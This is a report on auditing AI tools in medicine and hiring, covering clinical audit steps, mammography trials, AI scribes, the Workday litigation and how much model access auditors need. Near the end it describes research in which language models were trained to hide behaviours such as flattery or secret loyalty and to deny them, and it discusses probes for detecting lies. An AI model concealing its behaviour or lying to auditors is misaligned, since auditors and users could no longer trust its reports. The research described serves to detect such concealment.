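*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding a clinical tool's errors before they harm patients. The paper adapts the procedure from a general method for companies auditing their own AI, and illustrates it with a tool that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

1. Scoping. The auditor records the tool's intended use and its intended impact. The hip tool is meant to detect fractures, and the hospital hopes this will get patients into surgery sooner. The auditor also names any outcome so serious that it should never happen.

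2. Mapping. The auditor follows the clinical task from the data that reach the tool to the care that patients receive, and lists what could go wrong using failure mode and effects analysis. For the hip tool, the auditor scored each failure's severity and frequency from 1 to 4. Difficulty of detection was left out because staff couldn't easily detect most of the failures. Liu and colleagues use the scores only to rank risks, and warn against treating any total as safe.

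3. Collecting material. This includes descriptions of the data and the model, earlier test results and, where possible, access to the tool itself.

4. Testing. The auditor examines individual errors, compares subgroups and tries to make the tool fail.

5. Reflection. The developer and the hospital decide what to change, whether to keep using the tool and when to audit it again.

#### Looking at the errors one by one

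The hip tool was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. Looking through its errors, the auditor repeatedly found hips with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Nobody had labelled these cases in the data, so the auditor labelled them all and found that the tool was wrong in 50% of them. Comparing patients by age, sex and race would probably not have revealed this.

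Knowledge of clinical practice can suggest other groups to test. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, and it worked worst for those who most needed it.

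The auditor can also change the input deliberately. Researchers who did this with a COVID-19 model found that the left and right markers on an X-ray, and the position of the patient's shoulders, could mislead it.

As in hiring audits, testing many groups produces some bad results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as tentative and advise confirming them in a larger sample.

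#### What happens after a bad result

A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually can't alter the model, but it can add a human check, stop using the tool for certain patients or withdraw it. Not using the hip tool on patients with deformed bones would avoid many errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care.

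They also recommend a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance agreed in advance. The hospital group might decide to switch off its sepsis alert if sensitivity fell below 45%, and would then need another way to detect sepsis.

Liu and colleagues do not specify who should carry out the audit, but they favour joint work by developers and users. An outside auditor can follow the same steps with more independence, but will need help from staff who know how the hospital works.

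### What different kinds of evidence can show

An auditor may find that a tool has excellent test results but almost no evidence about its effect on patients. Four kinds of study are common.

| Evidence | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Run the tool on past patients whose outcomes are known | The data may be old, and no clinician responds to the output |
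| Silent trial | Run the tool on current patients without showing staff the output | It can't show how the tool changes care |
| Monitoring after launch | Track the tool's inputs, outputs and errors in routine use | The tool can change the outcomes used to judge it |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the tool | It takes years, and the developer may update the tool meanwhile |

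#### Old mammograms and a silent trial

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a large retrospective study and a silent trial of Google's breast screening AI, and shows why a hospital might want a silent trial even after such a study. Several of the researchers work for Google.

The researchers first ran the AI on mammograms from 115,973 women whom the National Health Service had screened in 2015 and 2016. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The sensitivities look low because they include cancers found during 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. That count leaves out every cancer the original screening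 missed, including those an additional reader would be most useful for finding.

The researchers then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023. At one screening service it would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but the threshold the researchers had set using data from 2016 was too low.

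After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the sites had launched the AI at the original threshold, readers would have had to handle many unnecessary referrals.

Equipment may be part of the explanation. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older machine from the same manufacturer. An auditor who had checked results by scanner model might have expected trouble.

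The silent trial included only 73 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. It also couldn't show whether human readers would trust the AI when they disagreed with it.

#### Monitoring after launch

Kelly and colleagues found that results varied so much from week to week that drift would be hard to detect. Sepsis monitoring has the same problem. If the hospital group sees 100 sepsis cases a month and the alert's true sensitivity is 60%, chance alone could easily produce a monthly figure between 50% and 70%. Six months of data would narrow the range to about 56% to 64%, but by then a faulty update could have harmed many patients.

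A hospital can spot some problems sooner by tracking things that happen often, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients or the share of patients with a missing blood count. A sudden change can help staff decide where to look, though it doesn't prove that the tool has become less accurate.

An alert that works can also be recorded as a false alarm, because the doctor may treat the infection early enough that the patient never develops sepsis. The more effective the alert is, the more often this could happen. Only a comparison with similar patients whose doctors saw no alert can show the benefit.

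#### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden provides that comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results in January. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

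The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. This is a better test than the number of cancers found, because screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm.

| | With AI | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
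| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These figures come from the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was meaningfully worse, and the result supports the claim that it was not. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

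The other results favour the AI more clearly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The panel thinks finding the extra cancers was probably a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

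A hospital outside Sweden still has to check how closely its own screening resembles Sweden's. Sweden usually screens women every 18 months to two years, while the UK screens them every three years. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a US hospital could not go from two readers to one for low-scoring cases, as the Swedish programme did.

The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, with almost no change for interval cancers. The newer version may well be better, but an auditor should check how many mammograms it sends to two readers before assuming that the trial's savings still apply.

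### Tools that write notes

Sensitivity and specificity suit a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, but they are harder to apply to an AI scribe, which drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. A draft can be mostly right and still omit an allergy or include a symptom the patient denied.

Recent tests of related tools suggest which errors to count. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* evaluated a tool that takes a patient's medical history. Across 100 scenarios, the researchers found 58 errors, including 31 omissions and 18 additions that the scenario did not support. In three cases, the tool reversed a finding, for example by recording a symptom as absent when it was present. The researchers rated 28 errors as medium severity, including the omission of a fever, and none as high.

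Omissions may be the most dangerous errors in a scribe's notes, because a busy doctor reading a fluent draft is less likely to notice a missing fact than a wrong one. An auditor should therefore compare notes with recordings. Suppose clinicians listen to 200 consultations at the hospital group and list 4,000 medically important facts. The scribe's drafts omit 120 of them, and the doctors restore 30 before signing, so the omission rate falls from 3% in the drafts to 2.25% in the final records. The doctors caught only a quarter of the omissions, so their signatures are weak evidence that the notes are complete.

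The auditor should report serious errors separately, since one missing allergy can matter more than 20 missing details about a cough. The auditor should also compare error rates for patients with different accents and those who speak through an interpreter, because speech recognition mistakes could mainly affect these patients.

Expert reviewers don't always agree on the right answer. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* tested software that searches medical records for signs of harm. Reviewers disagreed about 28 of 300 charts, while the software failed to extract information correctly in 22 and invented a dose in six. If only one clinician had judged each chart, some differences of opinion would have been counted as software errors. Two reviewers should judge each scribe note independently, and the audit report should include how often they disagreed.

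### Who assesses clinical tools

Wong and colleagues note that US health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them locally. Outside bodies only partly fill this gap.

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical device software for a stated use and patient population. US law does not treat some decision-support software as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Like the EU's notified bodies, the agency assesses the product, not how well it works at a particular hospital.

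The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance encourages hospitals to test tools locally and monitor them, but it is voluntary. The coalition's earlier plan for a network of independent "assurance laboratories" to evaluate models also relied on voluntary participation.

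Auditors can also use information disclosed under US rules on health records software. From January 2025, these rules required developers of certified software to let users see details of the predictive tools they supplied, such as the training data and the results of validity and fairness tests. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing these requirements. An auditor should check which rules applied when the hospital installed the tool and ask for any documentation the developer produced under them.

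## What evidence developers and deployers can supply

In most audits, the organisation being audited holds nearly all the evidence. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, recommends that audits at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls on it. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. An auditor can look for test results to check a vendor's claim that its software ranks nurses well, but needs the release records to check a claim that nobody can release an update without a bias test.

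### Twelve kinds of evidence

An audited company can shape some kinds of evidence much more easily than others, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest to shape. The order is a judgement, and a badly kept log can still be less reliable than an honest interview.

| Evidence | What it can show | How the audited party could shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents | What the developer intended and which risks it considered | Write or tidy them after the auditor calls |
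| Interviews | How staff understand the tool and why they made certain choices | Choose who speaks and coach them |
| Developer's own tests | How the tool performed on data the developer chose | Share only the favourable results |
| Training-data records | Whose data the model learned from | Leave out awkward sources or gaps |
| Complaints | Harms that somebody noticed and reported | Make it hard to complain |
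| Observation of staff | How people use the tool in practice | Warn staff, who then take more care |
| Override rates | How often staff depart from the output | Count trivial edits as overrides |
| Outcome data | What happened to people afterwards | Pick a flattering measure or period |
| Change logs | Which version ran on which date | Omit changes to settings |
| Decision logs | What the tool produced in each case and what staff did next | Switch off logging or delete old entries |
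| Contracts | Who must supply, test or fix what | Very little, because the other party has a copy |
| Auditor's own tests | How the tool responds to inputs the auditor chose | Supply a different version from the one in use |

Records are harder to slant if a computer created them before anyone expected an audit, or if an outsider has a copy. A design document that the vendor wrote three weeks before the auditor's visit may be accurate, but the auditor should look for emails or meeting notes from the time of the decisions it describes.

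Evidence that is hard for a developer or deployer to slant may still be of little use. An auditor can't tell from a contract, for example, how well a tool ranks nurses. Interviews are easy to slant, but they may be the only way to learn why a team made a choice, and they help the auditor decide which records to request.

If recruiters override a ranking in only 3% of cases, the ranking may be good or the recruiters may not be paying attention. To find out, the auditor could add 50 invented applications from well-qualified nurses to the queue, each with a low score. Recruiters who pick out 40 of them are probably checking the ranking properly, but if they pick out only five, the low override rate is not evidence that the ranking is good.

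### An evidence request for the résumé ranker

The hospital group's main worry about its résumé ranker was that a qualified nurse's application would go unread. Suppose recruiters read only applications that score above a cut-off, and the software shows them the applicants' ranking but not their scores. The auditor wants to know how often qualified nurses fall below the cut-off, and whether this happens more often to some racial groups than others.

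| Item requested | Who holds it | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data | Vendor | To check whether it included nurses |
| All test results, including failures | Vendor | To compare the vendor's claims with local results |
| Dates and contents of updates | Vendor | To match each score to a version |
| Score for each application | Vendor | To find out who fell below the cut-off |
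| Current cut-off and other settings | Hospital group | To separate the group's choices from the vendor's |
| CVs and nursing licences | Hospital group | To judge which applicants were qualified |
| Race and sex from voluntary forms | Hospital group | To compare groups |
| Interviews, job offers and complaints | Hospital group | To follow what happened after the ranking |
| Which applications recruiters opened | Neither | To find applications that nobody read |
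| Earlier settings, which staff overwrote | Neither | To know which cut-off applied on each date |
| Recruiters' reasons for rejecting people | Neither | To separate their judgement from the ranking |

*Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (Borhani, 2025) notes that hiring databases commonly leave out the experience and skills that managers use to decide. An auditor may therefore see different hiring decisions for two nurses with identical records and be unable to tell whether the manager had a good reason.

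#### When only one side cooperates

Suppose that 1,000 of the year's applicants gave their race as White and 500 as Black. The hospital group interviewed 300 of the White applicants (30%) and 105 of the Black applicants (21%), so the impact ratio is 0.70. If only the hospital group cooperates, the auditor can calculate that ratio but can't tell whether the software or the recruiters caused the gap. Both explanations in this table fit the group's records.

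| | White applicants above the cut-off | Black applicants above the cut-off | Share of those applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker causes the gap | 500 of 1,000 | 175 of 500 | 60% of White, 60% of Black |
| The recruiters cause the gap | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 | 60% of White, 42% of Black |

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. The vendor would have to change the ranker, but only the hospital group can change how its recruiters choose.

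If only the vendor cooperates, the auditor has every applicant's score but not their race, so it can't calculate an impact ratio. The vendor could offer results from its own tests on other people, but Pymetrics' games passed that kind of test and still showed adverse impact in some jobs. When both sides cooperate, the auditor can match the vendor's scores to the hospital group's records by application number, without using names.

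#### Contract terms and legal duties

Employers have the most power to negotiate access to this evidence before they buy the software. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to negotiate clear rights to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias tests, and to settle what the vendor must do in a lawsuit or regulatory inquiry. The hospital group should also ask for notice of each update, a log of which applications recruiters open, and a history of settings.

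The contract should also let an outside auditor test the software. A 2024 copy of Workday's *Master Subscription Agreement* limits use of the service to the customer's internal business purposes. A customer with such a contract would be wise to get written confirmation that an outside auditor may submit invented CVs.

Laws fill some of the gaps in evidence. Colorado's documentation and record-keeping duties take effect in January 2027. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, hiring tools will have to log events automatically, and employers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Good records can also protect employers, since a US enforcement agency may infer adverse impact if data on it are missing, according to CDF Labor Law.

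Auditors cannot obtain records that were never made, even if a contract or law entitles them to access. If a hospital group has not logged which applications its recruiters open, the auditor can only ask it to start and return when there are enough entries to examine.

### A framework for gathering the evidence

Kim and colleagues designed their assurance framework to collect evidence about both a system's results and the work behind them. It has four parts:

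- A responsibility matrix sets six roles, from leaders to affected communities, against the stages of a project. The assessor uses it to decide whom to question about each stage.
- An interview protocol provides questions for each role. Alongside the interviews, the assessor collects data, source code, models and documents.
- A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor rates each aspect of the project twice, once for the process and once for the outcome.
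- A report template ends in one of four grades, with wording based on financial auditing.

Each aspect of a tool gets two ratings, one for how carefully the team worked and one for how good the results are. For example, one aspect is whether the tool fits the way an organisation works. Here, a team gets the lowest process rating if it never considered how staff do the task now, and the lowest outcome rating if the existing method is better than the AI on every relevant point.

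The first of the four grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The other three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to following best practice. The access grade is useful because a company that withholds its records still gets a visible grade.

#### The two trials and six interviews

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four employees of a private company about its tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already withdrawn. They also interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

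At the company, a leader said the project came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted concrete information on its effects but could not get it.

The trials also showed that interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Team members had changed in both projects, and the housing tool had passed through three teams. Some people without a technical background struggled with the questions. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

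The researchers then asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance about the framework after a 10-minute presentation. Most thought it covered the right people and stages, and they generally expected experienced professionals to find it usable. Three warned that assessors' skills and judgements could differ. One called the framework too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

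Kim and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed nobody from the communities the tools affected. More importantly, they collected no data, performance results or documents in either trial. The trials suggest that structured interviews can expose poor planning, but they did not test whether the framework would catch a biased or inaccurate model. An auditor of the résumé ranker might learn from such interviews that nobody consulted the recruiters, but would still need the scores to explain the gap in job interview rates.

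PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services and so has an interest in the subject, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

A regulator can sometimes get records that vendors rarely show outsiders. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited consenting developers and providers of AI recruitment tools. It published the results in November 2024. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* calls the insight from these audits unprecedented, because companies usually guard this information closely.

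The ICO's auditors examined tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. They excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*, so the findings don't cover recruitment software built on today's language models.

A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that many providers of AI recruitment tools monitored accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but some did not test for accuracy. Some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics. Others inferred gender and ethnicity from names, which the ICO considered unfair, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). An auditor who receives a vendor's bias tests should therefore ask whether applicants supplied the demographic data or the tool inferred it.

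The ICO's auditors made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. They asked companies, for example, to process personal information fairly, collect no more than they needed, and explain clearly to candidates how the tool would use it. The ICO (2024) said the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation, and it published questions for employers to ask before buying a tool. An employer should also ask a vendor for evidence that it made the recommended changes, since a company can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

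### What a court could obtain in *Mobley v. Workday*

A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but a hired auditor depends on the company's consent. *Mobley v. Workday* shows the extent of the court's power. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the applicants asked the court on 14 September 2026 to let them sue as a class. Workday opposed the request in November. It also asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

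The applicants have had mixed success in obtaining evidence.

| Evidence the applicants wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Group membership of the people in Workday's bias evaluation data | Workday said no such data existed, and the court accepted this (May 2025) |
| List of customers that switched on the AI features | The court ordered Workday to produce it (2025) |
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | The court refused, because of attorney-client privilege (May 2026) |
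| Customers' applicant data | The court refused, because Workday did not control the data (May 2026) |
| Workday's own workforce reports to federal agencies | The court ordered Workday to produce them (May 2026) |

The court ordered Workday to name its customers, which a hired auditor could not have forced it to do. Workday objected that disclosure could harm its competitive position, so the judge had the list sent to an outside administrator, who would use it to check who was eligible to join the case, HR Dive reported. The court also ordered Workday to provide its workforce reports, which count employees by race and sex, because the company uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. The reports may help the applicants show what Workday knew about demographic gaps, but they don't record who applied and was rejected.

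#### Why the bias tests stayed secret

The privilege ruling depended on how Workday had organised its tests. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Workday's lawyers chose the data, the tests were for legal advice, and the company never submitted the results to a regulator. The applicants argued that a lawyer's involvement doesn't make technical work confidential. The magistrate judge accepted that facts are not privileged, but found that the lawyers' selection of data could reveal their thinking. The district judge upheld the ruling on 24 June.

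Court powers are also less useful when the dispute is over whether evidence exists. When Workday said it had no data on group membership, the court treated the matter as closed. A hired auditor could have asked how the company tested for bias without that data.

#### Vendor and employers point at each other

The dispute over applicant data resembles the hospital group's problem on a much larger scale. Workday had suggested that the applicants subpoena the employers, as Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) notes. But when the applicants did, some employers told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

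Workday's contracts allowed it to disclose customers' data when legally required, but the court found this insufficient because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. Favro adds in *AI Governance* that customers could ask a court to block disclosure. The magistrate judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

The applicants caused some of the delay. They received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas to outside parties by mid-January, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

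The evidence still has a serious gap. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison doesn't rule out bias in the software. According to the applicants, a Workday witness testified that its recruiting product handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications would be rejected with or without AI. A better test would compare selection rates by age and race at employers with and without the features. Where applicants were allegedly rejected within hours, logs could also show whether a recruiter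 had opened the application first.

If both Workday and an employer consented, an auditor could get evidence whose disclosure the court refused to order. The employer can share its applicant data, and Workday can choose to show its tests. The applicants said that an external auditor had received the 2023 test data for one feature, Spotlight.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Companies that refuse an auditor's request mainly cite legal exposure, trade secrets and privacy. All three concerns can be genuine, but a company can also use them to hide bad results.

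#### Legal exposure

If a company's bias test reveals a problem, the results may help someone sue the company. Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. A company that follows this advice may have two sets of results and show an auditor only one. The auditor can ask the company to state in writing whether other tests exist, without revealing their contents. The auditor can then run independent tests.

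Lawyers may also fear that showing a privileged test to an auditor will make it available to opponents in court. The applicants in *Mobley* argued that Workday had lost its privilege over the Spotlight data this way. The court was not persuaded, but its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

#### Trade secrets

A vendor may worry that source code or model details will reach a competitor. The usual solution is a confidentiality agreement, which should protect the vendor's secrets without letting the vendor suppress the findings. Pymetrics' agreement with outside researchers met both conditions.

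For more sensitive material, the vendor can offer a secure room, where the auditor works on the vendor's computers and takes away only agreed results. The vendor could still load a different version of the software from the one customers use. The hospital group's auditor could check for this by running last month's applications in the room and comparing the applicants' ranking with the one recruiters saw. An outside administrator, like the one who received Workday's customer list, is a good option when the auditor needs only an answer from the records.

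#### Privacy

Applicants gave their details to get a job and may not expect an outsider to read them, but auditors can usually work with codes instead of names. In *Mobley*, the applicants asked for names but had conceded in their subpoenas that they didn't need them, so the court did not pursue the question.

A nurse's employers and dates of work may identify them even if their name is removed from their CV. The hospital group could keep the CVs on its own computers, let the auditor examine them there, and provide a separate file with only each person's application number, score, race, sex and result. If only two applicants for a post belonged to a racial group, the auditor should leave that group's figures out of any published table and note the omission.

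## How much model access, data and computing power an audit needs

A vendor will probably refuse an auditor who asks for everything, so the auditor needs to know which requests matter most. An auditor comparing how often a hiring tool passes different groups usually learns more from complete records of many decisions than from inspecting the model. Deeper access becomes much more useful if the auditor doubts that the vendor's answers come from the real system.

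### What each level of access allows

A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI tools, turns each input into an output through layers of calculations. These calculations depend on numbers called weights, which the model learns in training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes levels of access by how much of the calculations and weights an auditor can see. The table applies these levels to the hospital group's résumé ranker.

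| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor submits | Submit two CVs that differ in one detail and see whether both pass |
| Grey-box | Also scores or some intermediate values | See that the detail moved the score from 71 to 79, although both CVs pass |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | Calculate which changes to a CV affect the score most, or retrain the model to see what changes |
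| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Check whether the model learned from nurses' records |

Writers use "grey-box" in different ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a company that holds the logs, settings and instructions for a vendor's model but not its weights, which is roughly the hospital group's position. A contract should therefore list what the auditor will get instead of naming an access level.

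Developers worry that white-box access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run almost any analysis through a controlled connection to the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. But *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders who test the most capable models often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees. By contrast, the AI Act's seventh annex, as first adopted, gives the EU's notified bodies full access to training and test data where this is relevant and necessary for their work (European Commission, *Annex 7*).

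### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so rare failures may never appear. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which change to an input would alter the output most, which finds failures much faster than guessing.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of pandering to users' politics. If nothing in its intermediate values distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of even-handed replies.

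Casper and colleagues see other weaknesses in black-box audits. The results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a system can pass simple statistical tests while its underlying reasoning is biased. The auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. Explanations based only on outputs are often wrong about what caused a decision, and they give the developer little help in fixing it. They add that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the system.

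Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, rejected these points in her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She doesn't guess at inputs, but uses all the historical data she can get to see how the system treated real people. In her view, an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and whoever repairs the system should find the cause. An auditor who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't care how a system reaches its decisions as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests.

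*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it lets auditors observe how the actual system behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

O'Neil has the better argument about selection rates. Rejection harms an applicant whatever happened inside the model, and a large gap in selection rates is visible in ordinary records. Her approach works less well for a tool with no history or a failure that affects very few people. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples come from image and language models, where the worst failures may be rare or may appear only when someone provokes them.

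### Newer tests of black-box auditing

Researchers have since planted flaws in models and counted how many an auditor finds. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. In some copies, the model predicted too little risk for one group of patients. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions.

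It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. A person would therefore have to sort through the lists.

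Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two unflawed neural networks, which made its description of the models barely more accurate. The pair had reported a similar result for simulated clinical networks in *Computation, not weight access* (2026). These results are encouraging for black-box audits, but the planted flaws were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect those three kinds found all 24 flaws. Neither result shows how well a black-box audit would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

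Evidence from language models is mixed on whether more model access improves an audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. With the best black-box tools, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, it identified the behaviour 52% to 58% of the time. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than these black-box tools, partly because the investigator struggled to tell useful signals from noise.

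But some of the black-box tools set the start of the model's reply or dropped the usual chat format, which a vendor's ordinary product may not allow. In an earlier exercise, a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

### Varying access, queries and computing power together

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) carries out that exercise, measuring what an auditor gains from each resource. In the experiments, a small neural network called a probe stands in for the auditor. It receives what an auditor would see at a given level of access and produces a finding. The researchers varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries were available to it, and the probe's size, which represents computing power. They trained a probe for every combination and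 compared its findings with the known truth.

An auditor can use this method to tell when one resource can replace another. For example, if 100 queries with yes-or-no answers gave the same error as 10 queries with full access, the auditor could accept either.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

For this task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes. The synthetic data had five inputs, one of which marked group membership. Training pushed some classifiers towards a larger gap between the two groups' average predictions and others towards a smaller one. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group.

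| Change | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) | 0.04–0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02–0.10 |
| Deeper access, from yes-or-no predictions to all the hidden layers | 0.01–0.03 |

An error of 0.10 is as large as the gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, so extra queries can make an audit accurate enough to detect a gap that size. With 100 queries and a large probe, yes-or-no predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

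#### Detecting swapped responses

Access to the model's internals mattered far more for checking whether a developer had reported the model's real responses. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers for this test. The probe was given each query with either the model's real response or its response to a different input, and had to classify which it was.

The probe's AUC stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, when it had only yes-or-no predictions, however many queries it used. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

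#### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used four existing language models. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 for the type of lie the probes were trained on but only 0.67 for new types.

#### Why the results differ

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor measuring it mainly needs enough outputs. If one applicant's response is swapped for another's, the output can still look plausible, because a single "yes" doesn't show which applicant it belongs to. The model's intermediate values can help detect the swap because they carry traces of the original input.

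The fairness result therefore depends on the auditor receiving the system's real outputs. An auditor who gives up access to internals in return for more queries needs another way to check this, such as comparing the outputs with what recruiters saw at the time.

The exact figures won't transfer to a commercial hiring tool. Except for those on language models, the experiments used tiny models and synthetic data. The probes were trained on more than 1,000 similar models whose true gaps or responses the researchers knew, and no working auditor has such a collection. The charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical run would do worse. The reason for the difference between the tasks should still apply.

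### When computing power matters

An auditor can calculate selection rates on an ordinary laptop, but needs more computing power to find out whether a fairer model was possible. That question can decide a US employment case. If a tool has adverse impact and the employer shows that it serves a business need, the person suing must show that a less discriminatory alternative would also have served that need. Taken literally, this could mean training another model to compare with the employer's.

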